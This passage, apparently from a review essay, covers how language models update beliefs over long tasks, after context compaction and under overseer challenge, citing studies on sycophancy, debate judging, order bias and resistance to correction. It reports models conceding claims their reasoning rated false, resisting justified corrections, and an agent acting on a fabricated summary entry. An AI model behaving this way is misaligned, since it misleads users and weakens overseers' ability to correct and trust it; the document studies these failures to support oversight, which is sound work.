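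Another experiment changed only the position of such a clearly worded mention. Moving it closer to the question increased how often Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value from 15% to 37%. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either position.

When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, its internal activations still held information about the current one. A simple classifier that read those activations gave the current value an average probability of 85%. Guo and colleagues trace the error to attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text. In their simplified account, if a current value and nine old ones attract attention equally, each gets 10% of it, so the old values together get 90%.

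Strengthening attention to the current value raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 42% to 89%. Adding a line of text that restated the current value raised Llama's accuracy to only 65%, but it raised Mistral 7B's from 5% to 98%. Both methods need a program that already has the current value, and the attention method also needs access to the model's internals.

Frontier models often fail when the history is more complicated. Guo and colleagues gave them logs of 2,048 operations and asked for the current state of one item. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and another nine of its responses were cut off before the end. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt included the final state. These errors may come from losing track of dependent operations rather than from favouring old values. An agent that can run code could replay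 such a log with a short program.

### Long games and long reading

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* found that open-weight models quickly lost coherence over long interactions in games where they had to infer hidden facts about their opponents. The measure was the correlation between the updates decoded from the models' activations and the updates that Bayes' rule required. This correlation fell below half its initial value by round 10 of a repeated two-player game, and by the third turn of a poker game and a game of hidden identities.

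Llama 3.1 70B's updates were about the right size at first but later became too small, whereas the models in the biochemical study overreacted to new data. Inertia could explain the shrinking updates, but so could forgetting. Because evidence for one type of opponent tends to follow earlier evidence for that type, an agent that loses part of its old log-odds at every step will seem to gain less from each new observation. Grether's regression, with a separate slope for the prior, could distinguish inertia from forgetting.

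The models also acted poorly on the credences they had, so better credences alone would not have been enough. In the two-player game, choosing the best move given Llama's decoded credences would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement over its actual play. But stating the decoded credences in the prompt did not consistently raise the models' payoffs.

A model's opinions can also shift as text accumulates in its context, even when nobody presents a new fact about the question. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions before and after a long task. GPT-5 changed its position on 54.7% of moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. Its actions also changed after debate, with its choices shifting in 40.6% of cases in tasks that implied a position. Grok 4 changed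 its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long political texts.

Nobody knows the correct update for a moral dilemma, so a change of position may be a reasonable response to a good argument. Geng and colleagues tested whether specific information caused such changes by hiding the sentences most closely related to each question. On a selected set of topics, hiding 200 sentences left Grok 4's shift rate at 90% after conservative texts and lowered it from 70% to 53% after progressive texts. The researchers attribute the shifts mainly to the texts' broader framing. But some texts were as long as 80,000 words, so hiding 200 sentences may leave plenty of relevant argument in place.

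### What a summary leaves out

A long task eventually fills the context window, the amount of text that a model can read at once. The software around the model then replaces older text with a summary, a step that developers call compaction. If the summary of a code review includes only an estimate of 60%, the agent can still update that estimate with an independent finding, but it can't remove the effect of an earlier test that turns out to be invalid.

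A verdict without a probability is worse, because an agent that reads only "unsafe" does not know whether the earlier credence was 51% or 99%. The reviewer's finding, with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, should lower 51% to 34% but 99% only to 98%.

Summaries can also add unsupported claims. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, examined 667 summaries from OpenClaw, a widely used agent system. An automated judge found no source for 3% of entries recording exact identifiers, 21% of decisions and 68% of open tasks. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary recorded this as an instruction to send the list of films, and the agent sent every title it found.

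In 29 of 35 failed runs, the agent failed by acting on a specific entry in a summary. Tool output did not support 22 of those entries and contradicted another three. After compaction, an agent cannot tell whether an entry is a fact from tool output or a plan written by the summarizing model.

Summarizing an agent's earlier work does less harm when the agent can look things up again. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied how often the software summarized the agent's work on long research and programming tasks. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, because most of the progress was in files that the agent could reopen. However, instructions were more likely to be lost. One programming benchmark had three rules against cheating, and on average the first summary left out about one of them and the tenth left out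 about two.

*CompAct-Bench* (2026) likewise found that coding agents did better when compaction came later in a task, while search agents did worse. A search agent's findings may exist only in its context.

In *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agents, those that kept a long but limited history scored 13.7 points higher than agents that summarized aggressively and 5.3 points higher than agents that kept the full history. With the full history, rejected hypotheses and outdated numbers reappeared in later calculations, much like the old values in Guo and colleagues' dialogues.

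### Records outside the model

One remedy is to store conclusions and evidence separately and link them, as Doyle's truth maintenance system did. In *Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents*, Zheng, Hou and colleagues (2026) give the model a short list of its current facts, hypotheses and tasks. A program archives every action and result, and each conclusion lists the reference numbers of the results it is based on. If a later test fails or the model reopens a finished task, the program puts the original evidence back into the prompt.

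The method was tested with a DeepSeek model on 150 software repairs, three times each. PACT, the strongest competing method, keeps compact records of actions and results.

| Method | Repairs solved | Tokens per repair | Time per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 68.0% | 1,713,000 | 634 s |
| PACT | 83.8% | 368,000 | 400 s |
| Linked archive, evidence for current work only | 80.0% | 210,000 | 234 s |
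| Linked archive, also evidence for finished work | 86.9% | 209,000 | 237 s |

The last two rows differ only in whether evidence behind finished work can return. Letting it return added almost seven points and took practically no extra resources. In each of the three runs, 14 or 15 repairs succeeded only with that evidence and four only without it. The lead over PACT in repairs solved could be due to chance, but the savings in tokens and time are large. Keeping the full history did far better on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, where it came within about two and a half points of the linked archive.

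An agent can use stored evidence only if that evidence is brought back into its context. When Salle and colleagues saved the full context to a file and told the agent where it was, scores did not improve. A record can also preserve mistakes. For example, Zheng and colleagues' program checks that the cited evidence exists, but not that it supports the conclusion.

Min and Chen use a simpler safeguard, which deletes summary entries without a source. It increased the share of tasks that an agent solved in all three runs by 2.1% to 8.9%, and it requires one extra request to an inexpensive judge at each compaction.

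*LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) proposes a stricter record for fault diagnosis. It keeps competing causes under consideration and changes the selected diagnosis only if cited evidence and a separate check support the change. This should reduce unwarranted changes, but it also makes a wrong first diagnosis harder to correct when the evidence against it is hard to verify.

None of these systems provides a full theory of belief revision. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes it as an open question how to apply the AGM model to an agent whose beliefs are spread over memory, summaries and the language model's parameters.

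### Harnesses, training and fresh judgments

In a Bayesian harness such as BED-LLM, the model supplies hypotheses and probabilities, and a program uses them to choose questions that should be informative. If the model estimates every likelihood separately, ten hypotheses and twenty findings require 200 estimates. The advantage is that the program keeps every finding and gives each its full weight. However, Filbry and colleagues found that recent models did about as well in 20 Questions without such a harness.

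Gogleva and colleagues' experiment suggests that a harness could help by supplying each fault's predictions in the prompt. Their models were nearly perfect when given these predictions, but the predictions came from the simulator. If a harness had to get them from the same models, the predictions would contain the errors that caused the wrong diagnoses.

Training does not lengthen the prompt, but it requires access to the model's weights and tasks with answers that a program can check. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* adds to the evidence from BeliefTrack by tracking the probability that a model gives to the true answer during a game of Twenty Questions. Qwen3 models updated poorly even when the quality of the questions was held constant, and further training taught them to update coherently. Neither result establishes that the skill carries over to open-ended work.

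A fresh judgment requires no training, only a new model call that includes the original evidence and leaves out the agent's earlier conclusions. Those conclusions then can't sway the new judgment in either direction. If each of 100 steps produces 2,000 tokens of results, one fresh reading at the end takes 200,000 tokens. A fresh reading after every step takes about 10 million in total, so it makes sense to save fresh readings for important decisions or for results that contradict the current view.

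Gogleva and colleagues gave models a finished record of experiments and asked for a diagnosis. Depending on the model, 37% to 77% of the answers were correct, compared with 9% to 58% when the same models ran the experiments on those organisms themselves. This comparison overstates the advantage of reading a finished record, because 42 of the 43 records came from Claude Opus 4.6, and weaker models may have benefited from its better experiments.

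Restoring the agent's own earlier state is less promising. Wang and colleagues estimate that it would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

Rereading also can't supply evidence the agent never collected. In 108 of Gogleva and colleagues' sessions, the agent never altered the faulty gene or signal, and it did not name the right fault in any of those sessions.

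## Conversations in which one party oversees another

A person who oversees an agent can supply evidence that the agent never collected, or notice a mistake in its reasoning. How much this helps depends on how the model updates when the person speaks up. The code review offers three such situations:

- A security engineer tells the model that its assessment of a change is wrong.
- A manager asks the model whether it is sure about a patch that the model itself wrote.
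- The model acts as judge while a programmer argues for releasing a change and a reviewer argues for blocking it.

The engineer may know something that the model doesn't. The manager probably knows less about the patch than the model, which can recheck its work. The programmer wants a particular verdict, so the judge has to consider what the programmer left out.

### How far to defer

Suppose the model is 80% sure that a change is safe, and the engineer, who is right about such questions 70% of the time, thinks it is unsafe. The engineer would object to 30% of safe changes and 70% of unsafe ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3/7. The odds that the change is safe become

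4 × 3/7 = 12/7

which is 63%. The model should be less sure but keep its answer. With the over-reaction that Kumaran and colleagues measured in Gemma 3 12B, 2.58 times the correct shift, the model would instead fall to 37% and reverse its answer. (Applying the factor to the log-odds instead of percentage points would give 31%.)

Many experiments use multiple-choice questions. If a model is 80% sure of one option out of ten, and an engineer who is right 70% of the time names another, the model's confidence in its first choice should fall to 55%, and its confidence in the engineer's choice should rise from 2% to 32%. This assumes that the model considers the other nine options equally likely, and that the engineer, when wrong, is equally likely to name any of the wrong options.

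An engineer who repeats an objection is still giving only one judgment. If a model treated each repetition as new evidence, its confidence in its answer would fall from 80% to 63%, then 42%, then 24%, and it would change its answer at the second objection.

Even the question "Are you sure?" can be some evidence that an answer is wrong, depending on when people ask it. If a manager asks it after every answer, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the model's confidence should not change. If the manager asks it after half of the wrong answers and a quarter of the right ones, the likelihood ratio for the answer being right is 1/2, and a model that was 80% confident in its answer should drop to 67%.

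### Objections that carry no evidence

In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*, He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) asked two models multiple-choice mathematics questions and then sent the same short message nine times in a row. The table shows accuracy on the first answer and the lowest accuracy afterwards.

| Repeated message | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 Nano |
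|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 41.4% → 36.4% | 31.6% → 26.8% |
| "Think again" | 40.7% → 30.1% | 30.3% → 24.6% |
| "You are wrong" | 41.0% → 29.1% | 31.5% → 19.1% |

When the researchers only repeated the question to Gemini, its accuracy varied by 0.2 to 2.8 points, so most of the loss came from the challenges. GPT-4.1 Nano ended up about as accurate as random guessing among five options.

He, Ramachandran and colleagues also estimated where accuracy would settle if the challenges continued:

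long-run accuracy = chance of fixing a wrong answer / (chance of fixing a wrong answer + chance of spoiling a right one)

If, at each turn, a model corrects 10% of its wrong answers and changes 20% of its right ones to wrong ones, its accuracy settles at one third, whether it started at 90% or 10%. This explains why GPT-4.1 Nano improved by about two points on a very hard exam, where it started at 10% and so had few right answers to lose.

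These models are old, but newer ones also give in to users. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang and Zhang replayed a question, the model's answer and one scripted line from a user, then compared the result with the same replay without the line. The table shows how much the line raised the share of changed verdicts on 240 short moral stories, in percentage points.

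| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User questions the answer without giving an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the rankings under bare challenges and under stated opinions were almost unrelated, so a single sycophancy score can be misleading. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but in Huang and Zhang's test it did better on bare challenges and much worse on stated opinions.

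Some of these changes may be reasonable. A model that is evenly divided should follow anyone who is right more than half the time, and Sonnet 5 was easiest to sway on stories where its own answers varied. But the stated opinion also added 17.5 points on stories where the model had given the same verdict all 21 times.

GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers tested separately, changed its answer in only 2 of 24,000 replays. Keeping its answer was the right response to an unsupported challenge, but none of the scripted lines contained a good objection, so the result does not show how the model would respond to one.

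Models that resist at first give in when a disagreement goes on longer. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a mistaken user who kept disagreeing for up to 25 turns. A model counted as collapsed once it asserted the false claim in its own voice without qualification. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which the model had collapsed by turn 5 and by turn 25.

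| Model | False factual claims, 5 turns | 25 turns | Stereotypes, 5 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |

The factual figures include the 2% to 8% of conversations in which the model did not give the correct position at the start. Each conversation ended at the first collapse, so the totals could only rise. A model with a constant 4% risk of collapse per turn would collapse in 64% of 25-turn conversations without weakening along the way. The simulated user had to bring a new argument each time rather than repeat an earlier one, but all the arguments supported a false claim.

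### Sycophancy and ordinary deference

Sycophancy is agreement given to please. A changed answer alone does not establish it, because a user's opinion is evidence if the user is often right. *BASIL* separates sycophancy from a response to evidence by attributing the same opinion first to a third party and then to the user. If the model's answer shifts more in the second case, the extra shift comes from who holds the opinion.

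With GPT-4o Mini, a third party's opinion raised the log-odds by 0.32 on average, and attributing the opinion to the user added only 0.08, so most of the shift did not depend on the opinion being the user's. With the smallest Llama model, a third party's opinion had almost no effect, but attributing it to the user added 1.16, which multiplies the odds by about 3.

The extra movement did not always make the updates worse. When a model had moved too little on the evidence, pressure from the user sometimes moved it closer to the posterior implied by its own prior and likelihoods. Researchers who measured only the final error could mistake this coincidence for good judgment.

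*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that much of what people call sycophancy is ordinary updating that gives a user's claim too much weight. The researchers showed four recent models a claim supporting a wrong answer and varied its source. The models followed a credible outside source far more often than the user. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the more trustworthy source's answer.

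The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% to 90%, which is the right direction. A model that is 80% sure of one of ten options should keep its answer when a source with 20% or 50% accuracy disagrees, but adopt the source's answer when the source is 90% accurate.

To test whether the models were trying to please the user, the researchers told them either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases. The models understood who would see the answer, because they used that information correctly in a separate decision where it affected their score.

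*SPINE* suggests the opposite. Where Tang and colleagues could read a model's reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses they analysed. In one case, a user insisted that traffic lights detect cars by weight. In its reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro described agreeing as lying and planned to add a corrective note, but its reply agreed without one.

Both accounts can be right, since a single claim in a factual question may change the model's estimate, while a long argument may lead it to concede something it still rates as false. The second case is harder for an overseer to detect because the reply no longer expresses the judgment that the reasoning supports.

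### Questions about a model's own work

When a manager questions a model's work, the model can often produce new evidence by checking that work. Huang and Zhang tested this with a small program whose variables change over many rounds. The model had to determine whether one variable ended above a threshold, so each changed answer was either a correction or a mistake.

When challenged, Sonnet 4.6 usually went back to the calculation. Only 15% of its replies showed working without a challenge, compared with 70% to 91% after four of the six polite objections. Between 85% and 94% of the replies with working ended on the correct side. When the user stated the opposite opinion, the model gave up wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones.

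Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones. When it replied without showing its working, it nearly always changed its answer. In one such case, it had correctly traced 54 rounds of the program before the user disagreed. The model then said it was recalculating, but it showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value.

A flip rate would count Sonnet's corrections and Haiku's mistakes in the same way. Recalculating can also justify more confidence. If the model is 80% sure of an answer and an independent check that is right 90% of the time gives the same answer, the model should be 97% sure.

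Written working can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.6 a transcript in which its earlier answer came with a full derivation, either correct or with one error. After an objection, it abandoned the correct derivation in 4% to 6% of replies and corrected the faulty one in 38% to 57%, so it could often tell them apart. But when the objection gave no reasons, it was less likely to abandon a wrong answer that came with a faulty derivation than a wrong answer given alone.

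Models change their answers more often when an objection contains an argument. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options, then showed each argument to a model that had answered correctly. With reasoning switched off, models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their right answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. Longer arguments were not consistently more effective.

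Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session on the same question raised the rate at which it changed its answer by 7 points on average, and by 19 for one small Qwen model. A model that has argued for both answers has a reason to doubt each, so some increase is defensible. But the researchers had ordered the model to defend the wrong option, so the argument did not reflect real doubt here.

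### Debaters and persuaders

Developers have proposed debate as a way to oversee models that know more than their judges. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model decides. Ideally, each side exposes the other's mistakes.

The debaters themselves seem to learn little from the exchange. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten models and, after every speech, privately asked each debater to estimate its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3%, although the two sides' chances should average 50%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or more.

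Differences in ability can't explain the rise in confidence, because confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt stated that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, confidence still rose from 50% to 57.1%. Each debater had read two opposing speeches by the time it gave its last estimate. However, a debater can expect to win while doubting its own position, and Prasad and Nguyen did not ask the models how confident they were in the motion itself.

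In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 tried to change the opinion of Llama 3.1 8B over three rounds. Cheng and You report that 45 people reviewed 149 transcripts and found the changes in Llama's opinion reasonable in both direction and size.

This is weak evidence that the updates were the right size, because the opinions had no correct posterior. The reviewers may also make the same errors as people in card experiments. Cheng and You needed the ratings only to show that a model can stand in for a human audience.

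Their framework, Bayesian persuasion, also implies that a judge who updates well can still be influenced by whoever chooses the evidence. Suppose a judge blocks any change that is at least 50% likely to be unsafe. One in five changes is unsafe, so without further evidence the judge blocks none. A reviewer who wants as many changes blocked as possible is allowed to choose the test, and picks one that flags every unsafe change and a quarter of the safe ones. Of 100 changes, it flags 20 unsafe and 20 safe ones. Each flagged change is exactly 50% likely to be unsafe, so the judge blocks all 40.

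The judge made no mistake, and the average credence is still 20%, but the reviewer influenced the verdicts by choosing what the judge would learn. An overseer who relies on a model judge therefore needs some control over which evidence the parties collect.

### Judges and the order of speeches

A judge that drops its earlier judgment each time it hears a new argument will side with whoever speaks last. Suppose the programmer's argument multiplies the odds that a change is safe by 4, and the reviewer's divides them by 4. A judge that starts at 50% should be back at 50% after hearing both.

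| Judge | Programmer speaks last | Reviewer speaks last |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 50% |
| Keeps only the latest argument | 80% | 20% |
| Gives the second argument half weight | 33% | 67% |

Recent debate experiments look more like the bottom row. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), three open-weight models judged every debate in both orders. Their instructions included a background belief, but order also affected their judgments without it.

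| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | After, correct side first | After, correct side second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81.5% | 89.6% | 58.6% |
| Llama | 81.0% | 86.5% | 53.5% |
| Gemma | 77.0% | 94.8% | 29.3% |

Both columns cover the same debates, so Gemma's verdict must have depended on the speaking order in at least 65% of them, and the other two judges' verdicts in at least 31%. Whether the debate helped or harmed these judges depended on who spoke first.

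Human judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) also favored the side that spoke first. They chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Simulated jurors in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) held on to early impressions too, and a defendant's own statement could help or hurt their case.

Kawada and Kellis, by contrast, found that the later of two messages had more influence. Their messages proposed answers to arithmetic problems, while a debater's opening speech can affect how the judge interprets the rest of the debate. Neither result predicts which side will benefit in a new setting. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models decided legal disputes, and reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model.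 A consistent preference for the first or second party often could not explain all of these changes.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared debate with hearing a single adviser argue for one answer. A correct adviser helped GPT-4o and a small Qwen model more than debate did, but a wrong adviser hurt them more. Debate made the weaker judge more robust, though speaking order still mattered.

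Telling a judge to be sceptical does not reliably improve its verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined debates about program code in which the judge's verdict changed for the worse after it heard more than the opening statements. The original instructions told the judge to distrust a speaker's self-defence and to verify the code independently. Replacing these with simpler ones improved the smaller judge's verdicts when there was one speaker, but made almost no difference when there were two. The effect on ordinary debates may be smaller, because the test used only cases in which the verdict had worsened.

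### Echoes and stubborn models

Overseers often consult a model for a second opinion. Suppose an engineer reviewing a change is 70% sure that it is unsafe, and the model, judging independently, is right 80% of the time. If the model agrees, the engineer should be about 90% sure. If the model only repeats what the engineer thinks, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the engineer should stay at 70%.

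An engineer who doesn't know that the model is echoing them will still raise their confidence to 90%. Even if the model repeats the engineer's view half the time and judges independently otherwise, its agreement justifies only 78% confidence.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes a similar argument about people who test an idea by asking a chatbot for examples. If the chatbot picks examples that fit the idea and the person takes them for a fair sample, the person will become more confident without getting closer to the truth, even if they are unbiased and update their beliefs perfectly.

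The opposite error, giving new evidence too little weight, leaves the overseer unable to correct the model. Suppose the engineer supplies a test result that is 20 times as likely for an unsafe change as for a safe one. A model that was 80% sure the change was safe should now be 17% sure, but one that gives new evidence a fifth of its proper weight would still be 69% sure.

Making models less sycophantic often makes them less likely to accept corrections. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted answers suggested by the user and by a credible source. Half the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, and the rest were wrong answers to questions it had got right.

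| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted the credible source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

A model that always recognised the better answer would score 50% in both columns. Sonnet 5 must have accepted at least 96% of the credible source's wrong answers, while Opus 5 can have accepted at most 54% of the corrections. System prompts that discouraged sycophancy made models less likely to accept wrong answers, but also less likely to accept corrections.

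Sycophancy and openness to correction partly depend on the same weights. Shapira and colleagues removed 1,000 of the billions of weights in each of two small models, choosing ones that supported sycophancy. The models then yielded less to users, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. Their general abilities barely changed.

Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less likely to accept justified corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, training Llama 3.1 8B to withstand pressure on a fact-checking task reduced unsupported changes by 33 points and justified corrections by about 50. Training the model both to resist pressure and to accept justified corrections helped, but did not remove the conflict on every dataset.

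The same study found that models can both give in to users and give too little weight to what they say. All four models often abandoned right answers when a user pressed a wrong one. Yet they corrected their own mistakes 7 to 15 points less often when the user stated the content of a reference note as their own claim than when the same content appeared as a note.

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports this trade-off for models that see other models' answers. Prompts and similar methods that made models better at resisting wrong answers made them worse at accepting right ones, and vice versa. Improving both required new information about which answer was correct, such as evidence the model could produce itself. Sonnet 4.6's recalculations are an example of such evidence.

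An overseer can make a correction easier for a model to accept by including the evidence. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) tested models whose stored notes no longer contained the source of a value. When someone supplied the correct value as an instruction, Claude Opus adopted it in 22% of trials and otherwise declined to answer. When the original source was available, models recovered the right value even if the correction pointed to the wrong place.

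### Stopping without agreeing

An agent should respond differently to an instruction to stop than to an argument about the facts. If the engineer tells an agent to halt a release, the agent can halt and still report that it is 80% sure the change is safe. How much the instruction should lower this estimate depends on the engineer's reason. The estimate should stay at 80% if the budget ran out (a likelihood ratio of 1), but fall if the engineer thinks the code is unsafe (a ratio of 3/7 in the example above).

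If an agent obeyed only when persuaded, oversight would fail when it is most needed. Suppose faulty reasoning has made the agent 99% sure that the change is safe. The engineer objects, and the agent uses Bayes' rule to lower its estimate to 98%. It has updated correctly from a bad starting point, but it would still carry on with the release. The engineer's authority to stop the release therefore can't depend on changing the agent's estimate.

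*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Anthropic says Claude should not undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, partly because current models can act harmfully through mistaken beliefs. Claude does not have to agree, and it may express strong disagreement through legitimate channels.

Lowering the model's estimate to match the engineer's instruction would also make the record misleading. It would show that both the engineer and the model judged the change unsafe, when only the engineer did. Someone later deciding whether to resume the release would count the engineer's judgment twice.

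Models seem to let instructions affect what they assert. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures how far the credence expressed in a model's reply follows the user's apparent view. The score is the slope on the log-odds scale, multiplied by 100. The study tested 18 models on 349 claims and removed prompts that contained new evidence, so a score near zero is best.

Among current flagship models, scores in ordinary conversation ranged from about 0 for Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2. With a score of 28, a model's confidence in a claim rises from 50% to 65% when the user's rises from 50% to 90%. When the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true, scores rose to between 17 and 70, with Fable 5 at 19. With a score of 70, the same change in the user's confidence would raise the model's to 82%.

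Going along with a premise is often part of the task, as in writing a story. Botas and colleagues therefore kept only tasks where an accurate answer clearly mattered to the user. In those cases, a model can do the work and add that the premise is probably false.

### Checks an overseer can run

An overseer can learn little from a changed answer without knowing the model's earlier credence, since a model at 55% should respond differently to the same objection than a model at 95%. The model's confidence after the change is no substitute. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) reports that models that abandoned a right answer gave the new wrong one an average probability of 92%. The overseer should ask for a credence before and after the objection, using the same wording both times.

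The wording of the question should not favour one reply. Huang and Zhang found that objections often pushed models toward the word "no", whatever the question. Asking both "Is the change safe?" and "Is the change unsafe?" helps to distinguish this tendency from a real change of view.

The objection should also vary. *Not One Belief* (2026) notes that studies usually combine disagreement with a specific alternative answer, so their results don't show which of the two moved the model. The table shows a model that starts 80% sure a change is safe. The echo treats any challenge as the engineer's verdict and considers only the latest message, while the stubborn model gives each message a fifth of its proper weight.

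| Second message | Correct | Echo | Stubborn |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?", asked after every answer | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| The engineer, right 70% of the time, disagrees | 63% | 30% | 77% |
| A test result 20 times as likely if the change is unsafe | 17% | 5% | 69% |

A stubborn model looks perfect when it is challenged only without evidence. Its stubbornness becomes clear only when it is shown the test result, so every test of sycophancy needs some objections that should change the model's judgment.

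Another version would include the alternative answer without attributing it to a speaker. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, a single unattributed wrong answer had more effect (91.6%) than one from a named speaker (51.3%). Without this comparison, an overseer could mistake the effect of the text for deference to a person.

When a model judges a dispute, the overseer should present the arguments in both orders. If the verdict changes, either the case is too close for that model to judge or the verdict depends on the model's order bias, and a person should review the case. Averaging the two results would hide the disagreement.

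A model's verdict after a long argument is worth checking against a fresh judgment in a new conversation. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) presented models with the same disagreement either as a user's objection to their answer or as two answers side by side to choose between. According to Nikeghbal and colleagues' account of this work, models often gave in to the user's objection even when they could pick the right answer side by side.

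Asking the model to reflect in the same conversation takes less compute but is less selective. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026), models could revise their answers after seeing those of other models, and were then asked to reflect. When the other models had disagreed among themselves, reflection undid 45% of the harmful revisions and 30% of the beneficial ones, so it helps overall only if there are more than two harmful revisions for every three beneficial ones.

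The fresh conversation needs to include anything new that the overseer contributed. Without that correction, the model will return to its first answer. If the fresh verdict matches the first one, the overseer learns that the original conversation did not cause it, but does not gain an independent opinion, because the same model gave both verdicts.
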